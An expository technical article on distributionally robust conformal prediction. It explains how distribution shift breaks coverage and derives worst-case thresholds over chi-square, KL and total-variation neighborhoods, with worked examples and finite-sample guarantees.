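# Distributionally robust conformal prediction over divergence neighborhoods

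## How conformal prediction works and why a shifted test distribution breaks it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a set of possible answers. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. The user picks an error rate α, say 0.1, and the method returns sets that contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any model, good or bad, and for almost any data, provided only that future data come from the same distribution as the data used to calibrate the method.

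In practice that condition often fails. A hospital's patients change over the years, and a company's orders change during a pandemic. Distributionally robust conformal prediction weakens the condition. The user specifies a neighborhood of the original distribution, meaning all distributions within a stated distance of it, and the method enlarges the prediction sets until they keep their coverage for every distribution in the neighborhood. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) formulated the goal this way, and much of the later work builds on it.

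### Split conformal prediction

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once. It then uses the trained model with a score function $s(x, y)$, whose value is large when answer $y$ fits input $x$ badly according to the model. For a regression model $f$, the usual score is the absolute residual $|y - f(x)|$. For a classifier that estimates a probability for each label, the score can be the negative of that probability.

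The method also needs $n$ labelled examples that played no part in the training. These are the calibration data. It computes their scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$, sorts them, and takes as its threshold $\hat q$ the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest. For a new input $x$ the prediction set is

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

If $n = 1000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, then $1001 \times 0.9 = 900.9$, which rounds up to 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest calibration score. If the model forecasts temperatures and the 901st smallest absolute residual is 2.4 degrees, every forecast becomes an interval of plus or minus 2.4 degrees.

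That interval has the same width on easy days and hard ones. A different score, such as the residual divided by an estimate of the local noise, can fix this. In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call the score the most important choice a user makes. It determines how large and informative the sets are, but the coverage guarantee holds for any score.

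### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies on exchangeability. Random variables are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution, so their order carries no information. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

Suppose the 1,000 calibration points and the test point are exchangeable. The score function does not depend on any of them, so their 1,001 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the test score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, so it is among the lowest 901 with probability 901/1001, about 0.9001. This happens exactly when at most 900 calibration scores are below the test score, which means the test score is at or below the 901st smallest calibration score. That calibration score is the threshold, so the prediction set contains the true answer in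 exactly these cases.

For general $n$ and α, the coverage without ties is $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil/(n+1)$, which is never below $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only increase coverage. The "+1" accounts for the test point's own place in the list. Without it, the threshold for 1000 calibration points at α = 0.1 would be the 900th smallest score, and coverage would be 900/1001, just short of 90%. The "+1" also sets a minimum sample size. At α = 0.1, with fewer than nine calibration points, the required rank exceeds $n$, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns the trivial set, which contains every possible answer.

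This guarantee, called marginal coverage, is an average over both the calibration data and the test point. Once the calibration data are fixed, the true coverage is a fixed number near 0.9 that the user does not know. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this number follows a Beta distribution, and with $n = 1000$ its standard deviation is a little under one percentage point. A user with 1,000 calibration points should therefore expect coverage between 88% and 92%.

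The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so sets with 90% coverage overall may cover 95% of cases in one group and 70% in another. The average holds as long as the mix of groups stays the same, but it falls below 90% if the second group becomes more common in the test data.

### What a shift does to coverage

Write $P$ for the distribution that generated the calibration data and $Q$ for the one that generates the test data. The true answer $Y$ belongs to $C(X)$ exactly when its score stays at or below the threshold, so for a given threshold

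$$Q\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = Q\big(s(X, Y) \le \hat q\big).$$

The right-hand side depends on $Q$ only through the distribution of the score, which is a single number even when the input is an image with a million pixels. Cauchois and colleagues build their method on this reduction, as do Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. Even a drastic change in the inputs from $P$ to $Q$ doesn't affect coverage if the distribution of scores stays the same. Coverage falls when high-scoring cases become more common, which can happen even if the inputs change only slightly.

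As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of the calibration population belongs to an easy group, where the true answer falls outside the prediction set 5% of the time, and 20% belongs to a hard group, where it falls outside 30% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, as intended. If the test population is half easy and half hard, the miss rate rises to 17.5% and coverage drops to 82.5%. The miss rate within each group is the same as before, but the threshold is too low for the test population because the calibration data had a larger share of easy cases.

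This is a covariate shift: the distribution of the inputs $X$ changes, while the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. In a conditional shift, the relation between input and answer changes. If the groups stay at 80% and 20% but the miss rate in the easy group rises from 5% to 15%, perhaps because a sensor has aged or a disease has a new variant, coverage falls to 82%, almost the same loss as under the covariate shift. An observer can detect the covariate shift from unlabelled test inputs by counting the groups, but can detect the conditional shift only once the true answers arrive. Real shifts can mix the two.

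A shift can also raise coverage. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the noise in $Y$ grows with $x$, the score is $|y|$, and the calibration inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the test inputs cluster toward the low-noise end, coverage rises from 90.0% to 94.6%, but the intervals are wider than necessary. Their half-width stays at 2.51, whereas calibration on the test population would have given 2.13.

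The size of a distribution shift can be a poor guide to its effect on the scores, as real data show most clearly. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight classification tasks from one supply-chain database. The models were trained on records from before February 2020, the thresholds were set on records from February to July 2020, and the test records came from later in the pandemic. All eight tasks covered the same months and had a coverage target of 90%. One task lost 0.1 percentage points of coverage between validation and test, while three lost more than 70 points, with a largest loss of 77.1.

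Standard statistical tests detected a distribution shift in all eight tasks, but how strongly they detected it had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage (at most 0.19). Comparing the scores before and after the shift distinguishes the tasks where coverage collapsed from the others much better. In the tasks that collapsed, Lee measured a maximum gap of 0.68 to 0.96 between the cumulative distributions of the scores before and after the shift. The loss of coverage is the gap between these distributions at the threshold. Eight tasks from one database are little evidence of how common such collapses are, but they show that detecting a shift and predicting its harm are separate problems.

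### Mild tilts on nine regression datasets

One might hope that collapses need a pandemic. Cauchois and colleagues tested much gentler shifts on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. They split each dataset at random into thirds. On the first third they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. On the second they set the threshold for 95% coverage, with the absolute residual as score. The last third was for testing, and there they introduced a shift by hand. They found the direction $v$ along which the inputs vary most (the first principal component) and reweighted the test points in proportion to

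$$w(x) = \exp\!\big(a\, v^{\top}(x - \bar x)\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average test input. At $a = 0$ nothing changes. A positive $a$ favors points far out in one direction along $v$, and a negative $a$ favors the opposite end. The tilts ran from 0.02 to 0.64 in both directions, with 50 random splits of each dataset. Since the weights depend on $x$ alone, this is a pure covariate shift.

Even at small tilts, coverage frequently fell below 95%, and sometimes far below. On five of the datasets (abalone, delta ailerons, kinematics, puma and airfoil), plain conformal prediction did not maintain the target coverage even on average. Across all datasets and tilts, the median chi-square divergence between the original and tilted data was about 0.01. This divergence is the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1, where the likelihood ratio is a point's probability after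 the shift divided by its probability before. Changing a population's split from 50-50 to 55-45 gives a divergence of 0.01. Few people would notice such a change in their data or recalibrate for it.

However, the same $a$ can produce shifts of very different sizes on different datasets. Cauchois and colleagues report divergences of 0.02 to 0.05 for four of those five datasets and 3.65 for airfoil, so the failure on airfoil isn't evidence about mild shifts. The tilts are also artificial. The argument for taking them seriously is that the data already vary most along $v$, which makes it a natural direction for future drift.

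Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the loss of coverage on the airfoil data, which record the noise of aircraft wing sections. They tilted the test distribution of two of the five inputs and averaged over 5,000 random splits. With a target of 90%, plain conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the untilted test points and 82.2% of the tilted ones.

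The usual validation method, a random split into training, calibration and test data, would not have revealed any of this. The split makes the three parts exchangeable by construction, so coverage on the test part will match the guarantee even if the distribution later shifts.

### Asking for coverage in the worst case

If the user knows how the inputs have shifted, they can use the method of Tibshirani and colleagues, which weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio $dQ_X/dP_X$ at its input and takes the threshold from the weighted scores. In the two-group example, each hard case would count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each easy case 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The weighted calibration scores then resemble scores from the test population, and coverage returns to at least $1-\alpha$.

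*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the shift must be a covariate shift and that the user must know a high-dimensional ratio exactly or approximate it well. The ratio can be found by counting when there are only two groups, but it is hard to estimate for images or text. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, has to turn prompts into numerical embeddings before it can weight them. On a benchmark of exam questions, its sets have better coverage under a change of domain than those of the plain method.

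A conditional shift is harder to correct than a covariate shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weights proportional to the joint ratio $dQ/dP$ at $(x, y)$ restore coverage whenever that ratio exists. But estimating how the relation between $X$ and $Y$ has changed requires labelled data from $Q$, which are usually unavailable before deployment. Cauchois and colleagues add that pure covariate shifts are no more plausible in practice than other kinds, especially where unobserved factors influence both $X$ and $Y$.

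Another idea is to require $1-\alpha$ coverage separately at every input $x$. Such sets would keep that coverage under any covariate shift, since no reweighting of the inputs could bring the average below $1-\alpha$. But no method can guarantee this property in general without further assumptions about the data, and it would not protect against shifts in the distribution of $y$ given $x$.

The distributionally robust approach asks for less knowledge than reweighting and less protection than coverage at every input. The user does not say what $Q$ is, only which distributions it might be. Call this set $\mathcal Q$. Typically it is a ball around $P$, all distributions whose distance from $P$ is at most a radius ρ. The requirement is then

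$$\inf_{Q \in \mathcal Q} \; Q\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha,$$

so that even the worst distribution in the neighborhood leaves the true answer in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Nothing here separates covariate from conditional shift. Both count, as long as the resulting $Q$ stays inside the neighborhood.

The choice of $\mathcal Q$ determines how strict the requirement is. It is the ordinary requirement if $\mathcal Q$ contains only $P$. If $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution, then for any threshold some $Q$ puts all its mass on cases whose scores exceed it, so only the trivial set meets the requirement. Between these extremes, the task is again to find a single threshold. Each $Q$ in the neighborhood gives the score a distribution with its own $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, and the smallest threshold that works for all of them is the largest of these quantiles, the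 worst-case quantile. In the running example, protection means moving from the 901st of the 1,000 sorted scores to a later one.

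## The worst-case threshold over an f-divergence neighborhood

For neighborhoods based on an f-divergence, Cauchois and colleagues proved that the worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile of $P$ at a level above $1-\alpha$, so there is no need to search over the infinitely many distributions in the neighborhood. The higher level depends only on $\alpha$, the radius and the choice of divergence, not on $P$, the model or the score. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a chi-square radius of 0.1, the level is 0.961, so the threshold moves from the 901st of 1,000 sorted calibration scores to about the 962nd.

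### Measuring the shift

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the likelihood ratio $dQ/dP$. The user picks a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ and averages it under $P$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[ f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right) \right].$$

If $Q$ equals $P$, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. It is never negative, because the ratio averages to 1 under $P$, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Three choices of $f$ matter most:

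- $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here with natural logarithms.
- $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence.
- $f(t) = \tfrac12 |t-1|$ gives the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ assign to the same event.

Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ leaves the divergence unchanged, so $t \log t - t + 1$ also gives KL. Multiplying $f$ by a constant scales the divergence, and authors use different constants. Some use $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ for chi-square or $|t-1|$ for total variation, so a radius can be interpreted only when its $f$ is specified.

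The order of the two distributions also matters, because $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)$ averages over the calibration distribution $P$. When the hard group in the earlier example grows from 20% of cases to 50%, the likelihood ratios are 2.5 and 0.625, so the chi-square divergence is $0.2 \times 1.5^2 + 0.8 \times 0.375^2 = 0.5625$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.36. The same swap changes the KL divergence from 0.223 to 0.193 but leaves total variation at 0.3.

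The two directions differ most when one distribution lacks cases that the other contains. If half of the calibration population disappears from the test data, the ratio is 2 on the remaining half and 0 elsewhere, which gives a chi-square divergence of 1 and a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69. If instead half of the test data come from a group that never occurs under $P$, both divergences are infinite. A KL or chi-square neighborhood of $P$ therefore contains distributions that omit parts of the calibration population, but none that include cases that never occur under $P$.

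### From the joint distribution to the score

The radius limits how far the distribution of $(X, Y)$ can shift, but coverage depends only on the score. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to draws from $Q$ and from $P$ cannot increase their f-divergence. At a score value $s$, the likelihood ratio between the two score distributions is the average of $dQ/dP$ over all pairs $(x, y)$ with that score. By Jensen's inequality again, $f$ of this average is at most the average of $f(dQ/dP)$ over the same pairs. So if $D_f(Q\,\|\,P) \le \rho$, the f-divergence between the score distributions is also at most $\rho$.

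This step does not change the worst case, because every score distribution within ρ of the original comes from some joint shift of the permitted size. Reweighting each pair $(x, y)$ by the likelihood ratio at its score produces such a shift, and the resulting joint distribution has exactly the same divergence from $P$ as the new score distribution has from the original.

For a given shift, the divergence between the score distributions can be much smaller than the divergence between the distributions of the pairs. Cauchois and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for every $Q$ whose score distribution lies within ρ of the original one, even if the divergence between the pairs is infinite.

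### From the score to a yes/no event

Fix a threshold $t$, and write $\beta = P(S \le t)$ for its coverage under the calibration distribution and $z = Q(S \le t)$ for its coverage under the test distribution. Coverage is a yes/no event, so a second use of the data processing inequality replaces each score by the answer to the question whether it is at most $t$. What remains is a pair of Bernoulli distributions (distributions of a single yes/no outcome), with "yes" probabilities $z$ and β. Write $d(z, \beta)$ for their divergence:

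$$d(z, \beta) = (1-\beta)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\right) + \beta\, f\!\left(\frac{z}{\beta}\right).$$

It is at most ρ, which limits how small $z$ can be for a given β. Call the limit $g(\beta)$:

$$g(\beta) = \inf\{ z \in [0,1] : d(z, \beta) \le \rho \}.$$

A threshold with coverage β under $P$ thus has coverage of at least $g(\beta)$ under every $Q$ in the neighborhood.

In the two-group example, the growth of the hard group lowered coverage from 90% to 82.5%. The chi-square divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities 0.825 and 0.9 is 0.0625, only one ninth of the 0.5625 between the joint distributions. But a user who sets the radius to 0.5625 also guards against shifts in which all of that divergence comes from making coverage failures more common. The worst of these would cut coverage from 90% to 67.5%.

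### The worst distribution

The lower bound $g(\beta)$ on coverage is exact, because some distribution in the neighborhood attains it. Let $z = g(\beta)$. This distribution has the density of $P$ multiplied by $z/\beta$ at scores up to $t$ and by $(1-z)/(1-\beta)$ at scores above $t$, so its coverage is $z$. Its divergence from $P$ is $d(z, \beta)$, which is at most ρ, so it belongs to the neighborhood.

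Cauchois and colleagues also show why no other form of shift can reduce coverage further. Any score distribution in the neighborhood can be modified by replacing each score with a fresh draw from $P$ restricted to the same side of $t$. Coverage does not change, because no score crosses the threshold, and the data processing inequality ensures that the divergence from $P$ does not increase. The new distribution's density relative to $P$ is one constant below the threshold and another above it.

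For a chi-square radius of 0.1, the threshold that guarantees 90% coverage in the worst case has coverage 0.961 under $P$. The worst-case distribution makes all scores above the threshold, from the nearest to the most extreme, 2.57 times as common as under $P$, and all other scores 0.936 times as common. It introduces no kinds of error that do not already occur under $P$.

The worst-case distribution usually involves both covariate and conditional shift. Inputs on which the model often fails become more common, and at any one input, the answers that the model predicts badly become more likely. If a user is sure that only the inputs will shift, this worst case typically cannot happen, and the raised threshold is higher than necessary.

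### The raised level

The threshold has to satisfy $g(P(S \le t)) \ge 1-\alpha$. When $f$ grows fast enough (KL and chi-square do), $g$ is continuous and convex, never exceeds β, and strictly increases wherever it is positive. One can therefore invert it. Define

$$g^{-1}(\tau) = \sup\{\beta \in [0,1] : g(\beta) \le \tau\}.$$

The condition on the threshold becomes $P(S \le t) \ge g^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, and the smallest $t$ that meets it is a quantile of $P$:

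$$\sup_{D_f(Q\|P) \le \rho} \text{Quantile}(1-\alpha;\, Q) \;=\; \text{Quantile}\big(g^{-1}(1-\alpha);\, P\big).$$

The user needs $P$ only to compute the quantile. The level can be tabulated before anyone collects data, and the same table entry applies to both an image classifier and a temperature forecast. In practice, the user replaces $P$ with the empirical distribution of the calibration scores and makes a small correction for their finite number.

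How far the threshold moves, in the units of the score, depends on the calibration scores as well as the level. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write the robust threshold as the ordinary one plus a correction, which for an f-divergence is the gap between two quantiles of the calibration scores. In the temperature example, the 901st residual was 2.4 degrees, but the 962nd might be 2.9 degrees or 9, depending on how heavy the tail of the errors is.

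The same result appeared earlier in operations research. *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (Jiang and Guan, 2013) studies decisions that must satisfy a constraint with probability at least $1-\alpha$, such as a portfolio that must reach a target return. The probability must be at least $1-\alpha$ under every distribution within an f-divergence ball around an estimate. Their theorem reduces this requirement to satisfying the constraint with probability at least $1-\alpha'$ under the estimate alone, where $\alpha'$ is a smaller "perturbed risk level". Their $1-\alpha'$ equals $g^{-1}(1-\alpha)$.

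Their proof instead minimizes the probability of satisfying the constraint over all densities in the ball, with one Lagrange multiplier for the radius and another for the requirement that the density integrates to 1. The problem then separates into an independent minimization at each point. Since the constraint either holds or fails at a point, there are only two distinct minimizations, weighted by the probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. That leaves a search over the two multipliers, whereas Cauchois and colleagues search over one number.

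### Computing the level

For β above τ, lowering coverage from β to τ or less takes the least divergence when coverage falls to exactly τ. So $g^{-1}(\tau)$ is the largest β between τ and 1 with $d(\tau, \beta) \le \rho$. This divergence is 0 at $\beta = \tau$ and does not decrease as β rises, so a binary search finds the answer. For KL with ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, the search starts on the interval from 0.9 to 1. The divergence at the midpoint, 0.95, is 0.021, which is below ρ, so the answer is higher. The divergence is 0.067 at 0.975, still below ρ, and 0.124 at 0.9875, which is above it. At 0.98125 it is 0.090. After these four evaluations, the answer is known to lie between 0.98125 and 0.9875, and 17 evaluations are enough for an accuracy of one millionth.

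For chi-square no search is necessary. With $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ the Bernoulli divergence simplifies to $(z-\beta)^2 / (\beta(1-\beta))$, which gives

$$g(\beta) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta - \sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}\right\}.$$

Here $\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$ is the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 when the set contains the true answer and 0 when it does not. The formula is a special case of a result in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026). For any quantity with finitely many possible values, the lowest expectation over a small enough chi-square ball is its mean minus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times its standard deviation. The formula changes for larger balls because the worst distribution gives some outcomes zero probability. With two outcomes it changes only once, when coverage reaches zero at $\rho = \beta/(1-\beta)$.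 At β = 0.9 this radius is 9, which is the divergence of a test population where the set never contains the true answer.

Cauchois and colleagues state this formula for $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ but print it with $2\rho$ under the square root. The factor 2 belongs to $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, the version of chi-square that they define earlier in the same section, and De Bock's two-outcome formula confirms that $(t-1)^2$ does not need it. With a radius of 0.1 in the $(t-1)^2$ convention, the extra factor raises the level from 0.961 to 0.973, which is safe but makes the sets larger than necessary. Omitting the 2 when the radius refers to $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ is worse, because the sets are then valid only for shifts up to half the stated size.

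Setting $g(\beta) = 1-\alpha$ and solving the quadratic equation gives the raised level for chi-square:

$$g^{-1}(1-\alpha) = 1-\alpha + \frac{\sqrt{\rho^2 + 4\rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha)} - (1-2\alpha)\rho}{2(1+\rho)}.$$

Jiang and Guan derived the same expression. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the square root is 0.2145 and the numerator is 0.1345. Dividing the numerator by 2.2 gives 0.061, which raises the level from 0.9 to 0.961.

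For total variation with $f(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$, the Bernoulli divergence is $|z-\beta|$. Then $g(\beta) = \max(0, \beta-\rho)$, which Rahaman and colleagues also give. The raised level is $1-\alpha+\rho$ when $\rho \le \alpha$. Jiang and Guan subtract half the radius from $\alpha$ because they define the distance with $|t-1|$, which doubles every distance.

The KL divergence has no such closed form. The level β solves

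$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} + \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} = \rho,$$

and the binary search finds it. For α = 0.1 the three divergences give these levels:

| Radius ρ | Chi-square | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.926 | 0.937 | 0.910 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.999998 | no level suffices |

For small radii, the chi-square level grows with the square root of ρ, so it rises fastest near ρ = 0. The first 0.01 of radius adds 2.6 percentage points, while the next 0.09 adds only 3.5.

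The protection a given radius provides depends on which divergence the column uses. The KL divergence between two distributions is never larger than their chi-square divergence, so a KL ball contains the chi-square ball of equal radius and requires a level at least as high. For small shifts, KL is about half of chi-square, so a KL radius of 0.01 is most comparable to a chi-square radius of 0.02, whose level is 0.935.

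At larger radii, chi-square and KL give very different thresholds. Let $m$ be the miss rate under $P$ at the raised threshold, which the worst distribution increases to $\alpha$. When $m$ is small, this increase requires a chi-square divergence of about $\alpha^2/m$ but a KL divergence of only about $\alpha\log(\alpha/m)$. As the radius $\rho$ grows, the permitted $m$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\rho$ for chi-square and exponentially for KL. At a radius of 1, the worst chi-square distribution makes misses about 12 times as common as in calibration, and the worst KL distribution about 57,000 times. The KL threshold is then the 0.999998 quantile of the scores. A sample of 1,000 scores contains no information about that quantile, and the empirical estimate is just the largest score until the sample exceeds half a million.

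The function $g$ also bounds the coverage of plain conformal prediction under shift. If a threshold has 90% coverage under $P$, its coverage is at least 87% after a chi-square shift of 0.01, 80.5% after a shift of 0.1, and 60% after a shift of 1. In the regression experiments of Cauchois and colleagues, where the target was 95%, the median divergence was about 0.01. A shift of that size can lower a true coverage of 95% only to 92.8%, so the much larger losses in those experiments must come mainly from the stronger tilts.

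The calculation also works backwards, giving the smallest divergence that could have caused a given loss of coverage. Coverage on the worst of Lee's supply-chain tasks fell by 77 percentage points during the pandemic. Starting from 90%, a drop that large requires a chi-square divergence of at least 6.6, so a guarantee for a radius of 0.1, or even 1, would not have applied.

### Why total variation behaves differently

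Cauchois and colleagues require $f$ to grow faster than linearly, meaning that $f(t)/t$ goes to infinity as $t$ does. KL and chi-square satisfy this, but total variation does not. Suppose $Q$ assigns probability ε to a region where $P$ assigns η. The region contributes $\eta f(\varepsilon/\eta)$ to the divergence, which is ε times $f(t)/t$ at $t = \varepsilon/\eta$. As η shrinks to zero, $t$ goes to infinity. For KL and chi-square, the contribution then grows without limit, so no distribution at a finite divergence from $P$ can put probability where $P$ has none. For total variation, the contribution approaches ε/2 and removing the same mass from elsewhere adds another ε/2, so the total is ε even if $P$ gives the region no probability.

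The proof needs the growth condition for thresholds that cover everything under $P$. With KL or chi-square, such a threshold also covers everything under every $Q$ in the neighborhood, so $g(1) = 1$. Since $g$ is continuous, some level below 1 is always enough, no matter how large the radius, though it may be too close to 1 to estimate. With total variation, $g(1) = 1-\rho$, because $Q$ can put mass $\rho$ above the highest score that $P$ can produce, and even a threshold at that score may miss a fraction $\rho$ of the test cases.

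This is harmless when $\rho \le \alpha$, and the level $1-\alpha+\rho$ is then correct. For larger radii, the formula for $g^{-1}$ returns 1, but the resulting threshold no longer guarantees $1-\alpha$ coverage. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) uses the same $g$ for conditional shifts and therefore adds the condition $g(1) \ge 1-\alpha$ to its theorem. Ai and Ren note that KL and chi-square meet this condition at every radius. For total variation, they state the requirement as $\alpha \ge \rho/2$, but under their definition, $\tfrac12|t-1|$, it should be $\alpha \ge \rho$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the stated requirement is met, but coverage could fall to 80%.

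Jiang and Guan allow the reference density to be positive everywhere as an alternative to the growth condition, as it is for a density estimate that smooths the data with normal curves. $Q$ then cannot put mass outside the support of $P$. But the problem with total variation at large radii remains, because $Q$ can still move mass into a far tail where $P$ has almost none. Jiang and Guan's perturbed risk level still falls to zero when the distance reaches α.

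The worst-case distributions also differ. In De Bock's theorem for total variation, the worst distribution moves mass from the most favorable outcomes to the single least favorable one, which may originally have had probability zero. Coverage does not depend on where above the threshold the mass lands, so the worst case can be a kind of failure that never occurred in calibration.

Which behavior suits a user depends on the shift they expect. If a sensor starts to break down in 2% of cases and then produces errors larger than any possible under $P$, the total variation distance is 0.02, and a level of 0.92 restores 90% coverage. The KL and chi-square divergences between the scores are infinite, so no finite radius includes this shift. If instead one group of patients grows from 40% to 60% of a hospital's cases, the total variation distance is 0.2, which is too large for any finite threshold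 to guarantee coverage at α = 0.1. The chi-square divergence is only 0.167, and a level of 0.970 is enough.

None of the three divergences accounts for how far a score moves. If the scores have only a few possible values and each rises by a tiny amount, total variation can reach its maximum of 1 and the other two can become infinite, even though raising the threshold by the same amount would restore coverage.

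## Coverage with finitely many calibration points and a misjudged radius

The raised threshold is a quantile of $P$, but the user knows $P$ only through $n$ calibration scores. Estimating the quantile from these scores lowers coverage by at most an amount of order $1/n$, and using a score of slightly higher rank makes up for the loss. This result follows from a theorem of Cauchois and colleagues, which also gives the coverage that remains if the true shift is larger than assumed. Because there are now two radii, $g_\rho$ denotes the function $g$ at radius $\rho$, and $\tau = g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ denotes the raised level.

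### From calibration scores to prediction sets

The user chooses the error rate α, the divergence and the radius ρ before looking at the calibration scores. The rest is mechanical:

1. Compute τ, by the closed form for chi-square or by binary search for KL.
2. Compute the $n$ calibration scores and sort them.
3. Let $k = \lceil (n+1)\tau \rceil$ and take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $\hat q$. If $k > n$, the threshold is infinite.
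4. For a new input $x$, return every answer $y$ with $s(x,y) \le \hat q$.

Plain conformal prediction uses the same procedure with $1-\alpha$ in place of τ. For $n = 1000$, α = 0.1 and a chi-square radius of 0.1, τ is 0.9611 and $1001 \times 0.9611$ is about 962.1, so the threshold moves from the 901st score to the 963rd. This leaves 37 calibration scores above the threshold instead of 99.

*Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this recipe to check decisions that must satisfy a constraint with a given probability. It also gives the smallest sample size for which the threshold is finite, $n \ge \tau/(1-\tau)$. In the example, the minimum is 25 scores, compared with 9 for plain conformal prediction. With a KL radius of 0.1, it is 60.

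### The finite-sample theorem

Cauchois and colleagues first analyze a version without the "+1", in which the empirical distribution of the scores simply replaces $P$ and the rank is $\lceil n\tau \rceil$. Suppose the calibration scores are independent draws from $P$, the test score is independent of them, and its distribution has a finite divergence ρ* from theirs. Then

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\ge\; g_{\rho^*}\!\left(\frac{\lceil n\, g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\right).$$

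The assumed radius ρ determines the rank, and the true shift ρ* determines how much coverage the worst distribution can remove at that rank.

The proof starts by fixing the calibration scores, and hence the threshold $\hat q$. Let $F(\hat q)$ be its coverage under $P$. The worst-case bound of the previous section implies that its coverage under the test distribution is at least $g_{\rho^*}(F(\hat q))$.

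The next step averages over calibration sets. Since $g_{\rho^*}$ is convex, the average of $g_{\rho^*}(F(\hat q))$ is at least $g_{\rho^*}$ of the average of $F(\hat q)$, by Jensen's inequality. The average of $F(\hat q)$ is the probability that one more draw from $P$ scores no higher than the $k$-th smallest calibration score, which is at least $k/(n+1)$ by the ranking argument for plain conformal prediction. Since $g_{\rho^*}$ never decreases, the average of $g_{\rho^*}(F(\hat q))$ is at least $g_{\rho^*}(k/(n+1))$, and substituting $k = \lceil n\tau \rceil$ gives the theorem. Using Jensen's inequality loosens the bound very little, by about 0.02 percentage points in the running example.

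Plain conformal prediction needs only that all $n+1$ points be exchangeable. They are not exchangeable when the test point comes from a different distribution, so the proof instead assumes that the test score is independent of the calibration scores.

### The loss of order 1/n and its correction

If the assumed radius is large enough (ρ* ≤ ρ), the only shortfall comes from the rank. The $\lceil n\tau \rceil$-th score has an average coverage under $P$ that can be as low as $n\tau/(n+1)$, which is $\tau/(n+1)$ short of τ. The slope of $g_\rho$ at τ magnifies this gap, so the guarantee becomes

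$$1-\alpha-\frac{\tau\, g_\rho'(\tau)}{n+1}.$$

In the example the slope is 1.75, and the loss is at most 0.17 percentage points. Rounding up to the 962nd score recovers most of that loss, and the theorem guarantees 89.98% coverage. For a chi-square radius of 1 the slope is 6.4, and the loss can reach 0.6 points with 1,000 calibration scores and 3 points with 200.

To remove the loss, Cauchois and colleagues run the same procedure with a slightly smaller error rate,

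$$\alpha_n = 1 - g_\rho\big((1+1/n)\,\tau\big).$$

Applying $g_\rho^{-1}$ to $1-\alpha_n$ gives $(1+1/n)\tau$, so the corrected method uses the quantile at that level, which is the score of rank $\lceil (n+1)\tau \rceil$, as in step 3 above. Average coverage under $P$ is then at least $\tau$, and coverage under every distribution in the neighborhood is at least $1-\alpha$. With the 963rd score, the second bound is 90.16%.

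### When the true shift exceeds the assumed radius

Suppose the target coverage is 90% and a user assumes a chi-square radius of 0.01, but the true shift is 0.05. The raised level is 0.926, and $g_{0.05}(0.926)$ is 0.868, so coverage is still at least 86.8%. Without raising the level, the bound would be 83.3%. The table gives the guaranteed coverage in percent for other combinations with the same target. It assumes many calibration points; for $n = 1000$, rounding the rank adds at most about 0.3 points.

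| True shift ρ* (chi-square) | No protection | Assumed ρ = 0.01 | Assumed ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| 0.01 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 94.2 |
| 0.05 | 83.3 | 86.8 | 91.8 |
| 0.1 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 82.4 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

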